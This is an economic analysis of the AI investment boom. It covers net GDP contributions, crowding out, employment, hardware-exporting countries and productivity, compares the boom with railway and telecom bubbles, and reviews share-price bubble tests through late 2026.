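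Economists at the Federal Reserve made a similar estimate for later quarters. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They count only part of those imports, because some of the computers go to households. Leaving out a small correction, they calculate the contribution of each kind of spending as

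$$\text{contribution} \approx 4 \times \frac{N}{\text{GDP}} \times g$$

where *N* is spending in the previous quarter and *g* is its percentage growth after inflation. If spending worth 1 percent of GDP grows 10 percent in a quarter, it contributes 0.4 points to annualized growth, although GDP is only 0.1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

The table shows both sets of estimates, in percentage points of annualized growth. Soto and colleagues' figures come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

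| Quarter | GDP growth | Contribution before imports | Contribution after imports | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6% | over 1 | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8% | – | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3% | – | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

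The net contribution in early 2026 was about a third of growth, up from only 0.14 points in the previous quarter. Some of the increase may be due to timing, since neither estimate includes inventories, where equipment can sit between its arrival at the port and its installation. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) also gave a share of about a third in August.

AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. A contribution of 1.1 points would have been about 70 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, when the economy grew at an average rate of 1.6 percent, but only about 25 percent in the third quarter. In the first quarter the economy shrank, so AI's share of growth was meaningless.

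The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis credits AI with 0.97 points of growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than the 0.81 points that technology investment contributed in 2000, according to CFO Dive. Peerlabs (2026), a briefing site, classes the 0.97 figure as gross and lists net estimates for 2025 that range from about zero at Goldman Sachs to 0.4–0.5 points at the research firm MRB Partners. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a recent estimate by Slok. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the latest data unless it is also gross, because spending on computers and software in the third quarter of 2026 added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction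 of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

### The growth that would have happened anyway

None of these calculations shows what the economy would have looked like without AI. Companies would still have bought computers, and certainly software. Carpinelli and colleagues put software investment at roughly three times investment in computers, and much of that software spending has nothing to do with AI.

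In his November study, Furman puts current spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. He counts only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This excess emerged in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, with about 1 percentage point going to imports. He then runs the extra spending through FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996.

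The building boom by itself has made GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been and unemployment about 0.1 percentage point lower. When Furman adds the rise in share prices that came with it, the gain in GDP is 0.6 percent and unemployment is 0.3 points lower. Shareholders feel richer and spend more, so the stock market accounts for about half of the effect on GDP. (How much spending would fall in a crash is a question for the models of a bust.)

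Furman's 0.3 and 0.6 percent are levels, while the quarterly estimates are contributions to growth. Spread over the nine quarters since mid-2024, the 0.3 percent gain adds about 0.13 points a year to growth, and the 0.6 percent gain, which includes the stock market, adds about 0.27 points. Both are well below the 0.73 points that Soto and colleagues found for early 2026. The estimates can be reconciled because Soto and colleagues' figure is for one strong quarter and includes all software, whereas Furman leaves out software and the normal growth of computer spending.

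If spending stays at the 1.6 percent of GDP above trend that Furman expects by the end of this year, the gain in GDP from building levels off at about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. GDP would stay higher, but building would no longer add to growth. Spending would have to rise by another 0.5 percent of GDP every year for the gain to reach 0.7 percent.

### When data centers start selling

Furman's estimate leaves out whatever AI adds to productivity. Carpinelli and colleagues look instead at the computing that finished data centers sell. They estimate that yearly sales could soon add about as much to GDP as construction did, assuming most of the computing goes to final users.

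AI sold to households and foreign customers goes to final users, but AI sold to an insurer is an input. If the insurer spends $1 million on tokens and sells the same policies at the same prices, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the insurer's falls by the same amount.

The study has no data on how much computing goes to final users and how much to other businesses. It assumes that final users take a large share because few ordinary companies had adopted AI when it was written. That assumption looks weaker now that companies are buying coding agents in large numbers. Export data offer it only mild support. American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, rose 11 percent in a year to an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

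When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model and books the cost as research, statisticians count it as investment, so GDP rises even if the model never earns any money. GDP can also overstate the benefit of AI sales because it doesn't subtract depreciation. If a data center earns $30 billion a year from final users while its chips lose $20 billion in value, GDP includes the whole $30 billion, but the country is only $10 billion better off. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect a much smaller effect on net income than on GDP.

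### What else the money and workers could have built

AI spending can also displace other activity, which economists call crowding out. Furman says the boom came when the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment and inflation was above the Fed's target. The Fed responds to extra demand by keeping interest rates higher, which makes it more expensive to build houses and factories. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Fed, likewise argues that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and reduces investment elsewhere.

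The American data fit this story. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. Housing investment fell at an annualized rate of 7.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, its fifth straight quarterly decline (Wiseman 2026, *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March*).

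AI almost certainly didn't cause the whole decline of 0.7 percent of GDP, because remote work has reduced the need for offices and factory construction was falling back from a subsidized boom. If it had, the loss would be more than twice Furman's 0.3 percent gain from building. Furman's model already allows for higher interest rates, so subtracting their full effect from his estimate would count it twice.

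Aldasoro and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, compare countries and find no sign that AI investment is crowding out other investment. Since late 2023, business investment has grown faster in countries better prepared to use AI. Total investment is also higher in those countries, so the gains don't seem to have come at the expense of housing or public projects. But these countries may differ in other ways that favor investment. And if AI raises interest rates worldwide, it holds back investment in every country, and comparing countries wouldn't reveal that effect.

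Data centers also compete for land, electricity and skilled workers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warns that the boom has raised demand for all three before AI has brought broad productivity gains, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). If a factory is never built because a data center outbid it for a grid connection, GDP includes the data center, but no statistic records the loss of the factory. Statistics do capture higher prices, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that price increases for memory chips, software and other AI-related goods have been large enough to raise overall American inflation.

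### Jobs

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 0.2 percent of American jobs, but these jobs matter far more to electricians and to towns near the sites. They last only as long as companies keep starting new projects, so they would be among the first jobs threatened by a slowdown.

Furman's model implies a smaller effect on total employment. In a labor force of about 170 million, 0.1 percentage point of unemployment is about 170,000 people. The two estimates are compatible because an electrician who leaves a housing project for a data center adds to Goldman's count but doesn't reduce unemployment.

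AI use may be reducing employment in some occupations. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, American employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. Some of the difference may be a correction, because exposed sectors such as software hired heavily during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effects on the labor market so far to be small and mixed.

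### The countries that sell the equipment

The $71 of imports in the example is income for other countries, many with much smaller economies than the United States. Growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, annualized, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3, according to the IMF report quoted in Webull's *Riding on AI boom*.

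If American companies cut data center spending by $100 billion, American output would fall directly by $29 billion, or 0.09 percent of GDP, based on the split above. A $2 trillion economy that had supplied a quarter of the imports would lose $18 billion in sales, or 0.9 percent of its GDP, ten times the American share.

When a country imports most of the parts it assembles, it loses less than the full value of any lost sales. Mexico and Vietnam supply many of America's servers, but much of a server's price goes to the makers of its chips. Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips, probably keeps more of each dollar of sales than Mexico does. Even so, Carpinelli and colleagues report that Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of auto parts.

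Aldasoro and colleagues find that much of the growth in AI exports comes from higher prices rather than larger volumes, which adds to the risk. If South Korea sells the same number of memory chips at twice the price, its real GDP, which measures volume, doesn't change, but the country can afford more imports. Its income would fall if the chip shortage ended, even if data center construction continued. Korea's gains are also concentrated, with five companies earning 43 percent of its export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

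The exporters also depend on few buyers. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net imports of AI computing hardware in 2025, China Securities Journal (中国证券报) reports. AI hardware and related products now make up over a tenth of world trade in goods, so a cut in spending by a few American and Chinese companies would noticeably reduce global trade.

World growth has become more concentrated. Thirty-two economies account for 95 percent of it, down from 54 in April, according to AP's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). AI is only part of the reason. The strongest economies have close ties to the AI hardware industry and little exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Energy importers with few links to the AI industry, including many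 poor countries, face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. They have little AI income to lose in a bust, but demand for their exports would probably weaken, because the boom now offsets part of the war's damage to the world economy.

### Productivity so far

American output per hour rose 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that AI's gains are starting to arrive. Output per hour can rise without anyone using AI well, however. Economists split its growth into two parts:

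$$\text{growth of output per hour} = \alpha \times \text{growth of capital per hour} + \text{growth of TFP}$$

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and total factor productivity (TFP) is the output a country gets from given amounts of labor and capital. If *α* is 0.35 and companies give workers 3 percent more equipment, output per hour rises about 1 percent with no change in TFP. GSFM points out that building data centers also produces a lot of output per hour of work, which raises the economy's average.

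Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that total factor productivity (TFP) did not explain the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and that TFP was falling on 2026 data. Furman was more positive, estimating that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point over the whole period. On those figures, AI accounts for about a thirtieth of the increase.

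Timing is another reason to doubt that AI explains much of the improvement. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in industries highly exposed to AI, including finance and information, than in less exposed ones. But this pattern has been fairly stable over time, so AI can't be the main cause. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) survey executives and find that measured gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive.

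Optimists reply that large gains take time. In the "productivity J-curve," which Brynjolfsson helped develop, companies first spend working hours retraining staff and redesigning jobs, so measured productivity weakens before it improves. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have already worked out how to get large gains from AI. The argument is plausible, but weak productivity now is equally consistent with large gains later and with none. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas had found no effect in national data until revised figures in March persuaded him that one was appearing.

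Aldasoro and colleagues put the median forecast of AI's effect on total factor productivity at about 0.5 percentage points a year. Sustained gains of that size would raise GDP more in eight months than the building boom has so far, and they wouldn't require companies to spend more on data centers every year.

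## Comparison with railways, telecoms and earlier booms

Railways and the internet eventually made whole economies more productive, but many of the people who paid to build them lost money. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) finds the same pattern in four booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. According to the report, a real breakthrough each time attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify, then investment fell and a recession followed. The historical evidence is stronger for the poor returns than for the recessions.

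### How large the booms were

The British figures in the table are calculated from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history of the railway boom by a University of Minnesota mathematician. The American railroad figure comes from Advisor Perspectives' *AI spending boom massive not unprecedented* (2025).

| Boom | Year | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
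| British railways, first boom | 1838 | 2.1% |
| British railways, second boom | 1847 | 7.3% |
| American railroads | 1870s average | 2.4% |
| American telecom companies | 2000 | 1.2% |
| Hyperscalers | 2026 | 2.4% |

In October 2025 Advisor Perspectives judged that AI was still far from matching the railroads. Hyperscalers' capital spending has since reached the same share of American GDP as railroad investment in the 1870s, although some of that spending takes place abroad. To match the share of GDP that Britain invested in railways in 1847, they would have to spend about $2.4 trillion a year, three times as much as now.

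BIS compares how fast investment rose from its low point before each boom, but it measures different things. It uses the capital spending of a few companies for AI, British investment for the 1840s, and all private fixed investment in the United States for the 1920s. The choice of measure greatly affects the comparison, because on Odlyzko's figures total British investment roughly tripled between 1843 and 1847 while railway investment rose ninefold.

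The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun 2025) finds that investment grew at a similar pace early in the telecom and AI booms. Over the first ten quarters of each, inflation-adjusted investment in communications equipment rose 37 percent in the 1990s, and investment in information processing equipment and software rose 23 percent in the 2020s. The second category includes much software unrelated to AI, which masks some of the growth in AI investment. Construction differed more, with spending on data centers nearly tripling in that time while spending on telecom buildings rose only 8 percent and didn't surge until 1999. The Richmond Fed's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) reports that AI investment has added more to GDP growth than the dot-com boom did, though this seems to include imported equipment.

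### British railways doubled their revenue and ruined their shareholders

Private individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all the money for Britain's railways. They paid for their shares in installments, when the companies called for them. Share prices peaked in July 1845 and fell 64 percent by October 1849, but construction spending kept rising until 1847. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

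| | 1845 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital invested | £88.5 million | £245.8 million |
| Revenue | £6.1 million | £12.7 million |
| Revenue per mile of railway | £2,499 | £1,918 |
| Revenue per £100 invested | £6.90 | £5.20 |

Demand for railways was real, and revenue doubled in five years. But capital nearly tripled, and running costs took about half of the revenue, which left a return of roughly 2.6 percent in 1850.

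Several moderate errors were enough to produce this result. Official projections for the new lines put the return at about 7 percent. A line with that return might have been expected to cost £100 and bring in £11.70 a year, with running costs taking 40 percent of revenue. Odlyzko finds that construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower, and running costs took half of revenue. At those rates, the same line would have cost £150 and brought in about £7.60 a year, leaving £3.80 after running costs, a return of 2.5 percent.

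Railway revenue per mile didn't return to its 1845 level until 1856. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, first sold at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Almost all owners of railway bonds and preference shares did very well. These securities pay a fixed return before ordinary shareholders get anything. Some economic historians reject Odlyzko's view that investors were deluded, because dividends, growth and risk can explain the share prices of the time.

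British railway investment fell by 70 percent between 1847 and 1850, a drop equal to 5 percent of GDP, yet Odlyzko's table lists 1850 as a prosperous year. This suggests that the drop did not cause the recession, which began in 1847, while railway spending was at its peak, after bad harvests and during a financial panic. Many people at the time partly blamed the railways for the panic because their demand for money had pushed up interest rates. But railway construction also employed large numbers of people, and Odlyzko describes a serious argument that it had kept Britain out of a depression in 1846 and 1847.

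### American railroads and electricity

American railroads relied much more on bonds, many of them sold in Europe. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough Northern Pacific Railway bonds. Companies built about 7,500 miles of track in 1872 but only 1,600 in 1875. About a quarter of the country's railroads went bankrupt, and the recession lasted until 1879, the longest on record in the United States. Railroads later recovered and raised far more money. From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* puts their stocks and bonds at $1.8 billion in 1860 and $10.6 billion in 1897.

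Electrification is the weakest of BIS's cases. Private fixed investment was about 15 percent of American GDP in 1929 and fell by more than two-thirds by 1932, but that investment included houses and car factories as well as power stations. Bank failures and falling prices did much more to cause the Great Depression than an excess of power stations.

The industry's financing is still a useful warning. Many power companies belonged to holding companies that had borrowed to buy their shares. Suppose a power company is worth $100 million and owes $50 million, and a holding company buys all its shares for $50 million, half of it borrowed. The holding company's owners lose their entire $25 million if the power company's value falls by a quarter, even if electricity use doesn't fall. The utility magnate Samuel Insull stacked several such layers. When his companies collapsed in 1932, hundreds of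 thousands of small investors lost money.

### Telecoms and the traffic that doubled every hundred days

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition just as fiber-optic technology was improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and concludes that forecasts made in between were highly inaccurate. Capital spending by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. New carriers borrowed much of the money, often when they had business plans but few customers.

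The most damaging forecast was that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. The US Commerce Department repeated it in April 1998. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traces the department's figure to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. Odlyzko adds in a later message that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, but the public took the figure to mean all internet traffic.

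Internet traffic did double about every three months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it roughly doubled every year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that the claim of continued three-month doubling was easy to check. If traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have increased 17 million-fold, and each of the world's 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

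Many experienced engineers knew the claim was false but kept quiet. In NANOG's *off-topic* thread, Odlyzko summarized the reasons they gave. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the claim useful when asking their managers for bigger budgets. One carrier feared that if it reported slower growth, investors would think it was losing customers.

Investors made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to all telecom traffic. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives the share and growth rate of each kind of traffic on American long-distance networks at the end of 1997. The last column projects those rates over four years.

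| Traffic | Share in 1997 | Growth per year | Size in 2001 (total in 1997 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private business networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

Traffic therefore quadrupled, which matches Odlyzko's estimate. Capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies laid five times as much fiber and new equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much by sending many colors of light through it at once. If internet traffic had doubled every hundred days, it would have reached about 2,500 times the 1997 total, and even this expansion would have been too small. Investors who believed the claim had good reason to fear a shortage. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) explain in *Growth of the Internet* that the crash came when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic.

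Fiber-optic prices collapsed between 1999 and mid-2001. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell from $12 million to $1.8 million. A carrier would have had to sell almost seven times as many lines to earn the same revenue, but traffic only about doubled over those two years.

The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that American networks used an average of 3 percent of their capacity in 2001 and 10.7 percent in 2002, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* Carriers need spare capacity for busy hours, so these averages exaggerate the glut, but that need doesn't account for all the unused capacity.

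By 2002 more than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt, Communications of the ACM reports. Among the industry's suppliers, the component maker JDS Uniphase lost $56 billion in a year and the fiber maker Corning laid off 12,000 workers, according to Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber optic firms?*. Worldwide fiber sales halved in 2002 even though internet use kept growing, Graydon (2003) reports. Telecom companies' total revenue from customers also kept rising during the crash. The fall in fiber sales while demand grew is an extreme case of the accelerator effect.

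Even a company that forecast demand correctly could fail. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, assumed that traffic would double each year, and it did. But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get ships, permits and undersea fiber. Odlyzko told the mailing list NANOG in 2023 that many rivals got them, encouraged by the myth that traffic was growing much faster. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Data center owners who forecast demand for tokens correctly face the same danger if competitors build for much higher demand.

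If each kind of traffic had kept growing at its 1997 rate, demand would have caught up with capacity in about eight more years, around the start of 2010. Carriers laid little new fiber for most of the decade. O'Trakoun concludes that the investment was not wasted, because demand eventually caught up, but this is only partly true of the fiber itself. Odlyzko's impression is that companies never used much of it, because better fiber came on the market, though they ran some of the new fiber through the old empty pipes. Magorian (2023), a network engineer, replies in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that most of the old long-distance fiber should still be usable. Either way, the original shareholders had lost their money long before demand caught up.

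### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2001

Telecom shares were worth $3 trillion at their peak and then lost about $2 trillion, according to a *New Republic* article quoted by Blogcritics. Yet the 2001 recession was mild. The table compares it with the recession that began in December 2007 and became a financial crisis in 2008.

| | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 share index, peak to trough | 49% | 57% |
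| Length of the recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fall in American GDP | under 0.5% | about 4% |
| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10.0% |

Debt explains more of the difference than share prices do, since share prices fell almost as much in the first case. A family whose $100,000 of shares falls by half still has $50,000 and no debt. A family that put $10,000 into a $100,000 house and borrowed the rest loses its whole stake if the price falls 10 percent, and any further fall exposes the lender to losses. In 2008 the lenders were banks that had also borrowed heavily, so losses on mortgages stopped them from lending to sound businesses.

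Telecom companies had large debts too, but bond investors took many of the losses and could absorb them without causing bank failures. The effect of debt on the economy therefore depends on who lent the money and how much those lenders had borrowed. Two recessions are also too few to isolate the effect of debt. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates by more in 2001 than in 2008, and a growing housing market helped the economy recover from the 2001 recession.

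An AI bust would resemble 2001 if most of the losses fell on shareholders of Microsoft or Alphabet. It would look more like 2008 if private credit funds and insurers took large losses and banks cut their lending in response, so the ECB's comparison with that crisis deserves attention. BIS notes that shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply at the same time. But it warns that American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, so even a bust without a credit crisis could hurt more than the 2001 bust did.

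### How AI differs from railways and fiber

Chips don't last long enough to sit idle for years until demand catches up, as fiber could, but their short lives also make a glut end sooner. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity it needs, demand grows 20 percent a year and nobody buys new equipment. The glut lasts almost four years if nothing wears out, but less than two if a fifth of the remaining capacity wears out each year. An AI glut would therefore be worse than a fiber glut for the owners of the equipment but could be better for its makers, because orders would return sooner.

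Today's largest builders also started out far richer. Global Crossing had to repay its debts from its network's revenue, while Meta can use its advertising revenue. This makes a wave of bankruptcies among hyperscalers unlikely. Neoclouds are much less protected, and their position resembles that of the new telecom carriers. Profits can also prolong overbuilding, because a rich company can keep building after lenders would have stopped funding a poorer one.

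Data centers are busy, whereas most fiber was idle by 2001. This is the best reason to think AI is not yet where telecoms were at the crash, but it doesn't show that AI will avoid one. In 1997 internet carriers were also short of capacity, because equipment makers couldn't keep up, and the glut arrived within four years. Even during the bust, some in the industry denied there was a glut. eWeek's *Study fiber glut running out fast* describes a study, made with the carriers' cooperation, that found 63 percent of the fiber routes between major cities at or near capacity.

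Claims about AI demand rest on better data, such as Google's token counts, than the myth that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. But growth in those counts has slowed, much as the growth of internet traffic did after 1996. Companies that build for the growth rate of the early years could overbuild as the telecom carriers did, even though their data are accurate.

The most fundamental difference is that AI may help to improve itself. BIS points out that steam engines and electricity gave workers better tools, while AI might also produce new ideas. If it does, growth could exceed anything on record, and forecasts based on railways would be far too low. BIS also says this might not happen, because tasks that only people can do could limit how fast the rest of the economy grows, and workers who lose their jobs to AI would have less money to spend on what it produces.

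Faster progress could even hurt the companies that own data centers. Fiber owners suffered mainly because engineers made each fiber carry 100 times as much data. Data center owners could suffer the same way if AI finds ways to get 100 times as many tokens from a chip.

### What a few busts can prove

The BIS chose booms that ended in busts, so its list can't show how often booms end that way. Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence, because if half of all technology booms ended in busts, all four would do so one time in sixteen.

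Evidence from a broader sample is less gloomy. Wang and Chen, who call comparisons with past booms "useful but dangerous," cite evidence that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average returns, because gains in some industries make up for crashes in others.

The common arguments that AI is useful and that demand for it is growing quickly are not enough to justify the boom. Britain's railways and the internet were both useful, and demand for both grew quickly, yet their investors lost heavily. A case that AI investors will do better has to show that revenue will grow enough to cover the cost of what they build.

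Britain's first railway boom, in the 1830s, is missing from BIS's list. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and for several years skeptics seemed to be right. Then the new lines opened and began to pay good dividends. When skeptics gave the same warnings in the 1840s about a boom twice as large, investors remembered how wrong the skeptics had been and kept buying.

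## Share prices: tests for a bubble and the falls of 2025 and 2026

AI shares have fallen sharply several times since January 2025. A crash doesn't prove that investors had paid too much, as Britain's first railway boom showed. To judge whether shares were overpriced, economists compare their prices with profits or look for price patterns that suggest a bubble.

### What prices assume about profits

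The most common measure is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. In October 2025, the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) looked at 30 American companies strongly affected by AI, which made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500 share index's value. Their median price was 31 times the profit forecast for the next year, compared with 19 times for the whole index.

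A share price of 31 times profits can be reasonable if profits grow fast enough. Suppose investors eventually pay only 19 times profits for AI companies, as they do for other companies. For AI shares to do as well as the rest of the market until then, ignoring dividends, AI companies' profits would have to rise 63 percent relative to other companies' profits. If other companies' profits grow 8 percent a year, AI companies' profits would have to grow 19 percent a year for five years, or 13 percent a year for ten. Economists at the Bank of Italy, cited by the Bank of England, found that the valuations are justifiable if profits grow as analysts predict.

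The Bank of England also found that the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 was close to its dot-com peak. This ratio divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, after inflation, so one unusually good or bad year doesn't distort it. But it makes fast-growing companies look expensive. Suppose two companies sell for 25 times last year's profit. If one's profits have grown 3 percent a year for ten years, its adjusted ratio is about 28, while if the other's have grown 20 percent a year, its ratio is about 50.

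Anthropic's share price depends on large future growth. The shares closed at $88.30 on November 20, the day after they began trading, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, or about 19 times its annualized revenue in October. For that valuation to be 19 times its profit instead, Anthropic would have to earn about $80 billion a year, as much as its current annualized revenue. At a 30 percent profit margin, that would require about $270 billion in annual revenue. If reaching that point takes five years and shareholders want a 10 percent annual return in the meantime, the required revenue rises to about $430 billion.

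### Tests for explosive prices

Some economists try to avoid forecasting profits by looking only at how prices move. In a simple model that Wang and Chen describe, investors will hold an overpriced share only if they expect the bubble, *B*, to grow as fast as the return they require, *r*:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{t+1}] = (1+r)\,B_t$$

A bubble that might burst has to grow even faster while it lasts. If investors require a 10 percent return and the bubble has a one-in-five chance of disappearing each year, it must grow 37.5 percent each year it survives. As the bubble becomes a larger share of the price, the price rises faster.

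The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the best-known test for this pattern. Leaving out some correction terms, it estimates

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \alpha + \beta\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where *y* is a price or a valuation ratio and *ε* is random noise. If *β* is zero, the next change doesn't depend on how high the ratio already is. If *β* is 0.05 and *α* is zero, a ratio of 20 rises by 1 on average in the next period and a ratio of 40 rises by 2. Growth that feeds on itself in this way is called explosive.

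A bubble may last for only part of the period the data cover, so the test repeats the calculation for many start and end dates and keeps the strongest result. Such a search will always find some stretches that look explosive by chance, so researchers compare the result with what the same search finds in simulated prices that contain no bubble. The test can also estimate when explosive growth began and ended.

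The test can give a false alarm when the outlook for profits improves quickly. The table shows a company that will pay a $4 dividend next year and whose investors require a 10 percent return. The fair price is the dividend divided by the difference between the required return and the expected growth rate.

| Expected dividend growth per year | Fair price |
|---|---|
| 2% | $50 |
| 4% | $67 |
| 6% | $100 |
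| 8% | $200 |

Each time investors raise their growth forecast by 2 percentage points, the price rises by more than it did the time before. The price looks explosive although it is fair at every step. Dividing the price by the dividend doesn't remove this pattern, because the dividend hasn't changed. The same table shows that a share can crash without a bubble, because the price halves if investors lower their growth forecast from 8 percent to 6.

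This weakness is serious for AI, where a year of good or bad news can greatly change long-run forecasts. Wang and Chen therefore recommend combining the test with four other kinds of evidence: how much of a company's business depends on AI, what its expected profits are worth, how much hype and share issuance surround it, and whether its capital spending pays for itself. They would use share prices from 2018 or earlier, company filings and news coverage to test whether these signals predict later falls.

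The paper describes other people's research and does none of its own, so its verdict depends on their findings. It concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics." It rates the risk as highest for private AI labs with very high valuations, software firms with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and lowest for the leading chipmakers, which are highly profitable. The verdict is sensible but hard to disprove, because some group of companies will look overpriced in any boom.

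### Two falls that reversed

DeepSeek's low-cost model caused the first big fall. On January 27, 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value. The Bank of England treats the episode as a natural experiment, comparing several groups of AI-related shares with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which then had little exposure to AI. The losses fell on companies further down AI's supply chain. Investors had evidently bought these shares because they believed AI would always need enormous amounts of computing power, and they sold when a cheaper model cast doubt on that belief.

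Nvidia's shares didn't regain their earlier price until June 2025, partly because a trade war had hit the whole market in April. By June, demand for chips had risen despite the cheaper models. The fall showed how much the share price depended on investors' beliefs, but their belief for a few months that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips turned out to be wrong.

The trigger for the July 2026 fall was less clear. Subhani reports that the Nasdaq was 10 percent below its June peak on July 29, after hedge funds and other large investors sold technology shares at an unprecedented pace. Two days earlier the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT had listed its shares, which rose nearly 500 percent on their first day. Shares in its rivals SK Hynix and Micron fell because investors feared new competition, although CXMT doesn't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

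Technology shares had recovered by the second week of August, and the Nasdaq set a record on October 6. One would expect a quick recovery if many of the sellers were funds reducing their borrowing, since such sales are weak evidence about future profits. Good results from Amazon and Microsoft also helped. But investors had become more selective. SpaceX's shares kept falling after it reported better results than analysts expected, because it had spent more than $18 billion on capital projects in a single quarter.

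### From October's record to December

The autumn fall has lasted longer. The table shows its main episodes and how far the Nasdaq was below its October 6 record at the end of each. The S&P 500's weekly loss comes from Faisal's *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (2026), and the December figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

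| Period | Fall in the Nasdaq | Fall in the S&P 500 | Nasdaq below its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29 | 1.4% | 0.3% | about 5% |
| November 5 | 5.5% | 4.4% | about 12% |
| Week ending November 20 | 10% | 8.6% | about 18% |
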